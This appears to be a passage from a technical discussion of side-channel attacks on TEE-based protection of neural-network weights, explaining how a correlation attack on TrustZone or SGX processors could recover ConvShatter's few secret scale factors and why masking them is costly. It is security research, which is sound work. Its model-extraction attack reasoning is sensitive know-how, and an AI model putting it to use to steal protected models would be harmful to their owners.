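A TEE's calculations would probably leak, because TrustZone and SGX isolate software on an ordinary processor without changing how its registers switch. In the two-neuron example, the attacker knows that the GPU's result is 26 and that the TEE divides it by a secret number. Because the input is known and the secret number is constant, an ordinary correlation attack on the processor could recover it.

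The attacker also has fewer numbers to recover. A 768 × 768 layer has 589,824 weights but only 768 scale factors. ConvShatter works best with 4 to 16 shared filters, so a layer has at most 16 secret coefficients, and the TEE uses each one at every position in the image. Recovering a coefficient would probably take more than the 171 traces that Fillo and colleagues needed for a weight on a microcontroller, because a phone or Jetson processor is faster and noisier.

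Masking also takes less computation because there are so few secrets. The TEE could split each scale factor into fresh shares at every inference, but it would also have to keep the restored result in shares. If the restored 13 appeared in a register, an attacker who knew the 26 could work out the factor. Masking would therefore have to cover the activation functions too, which are much slower when masked.
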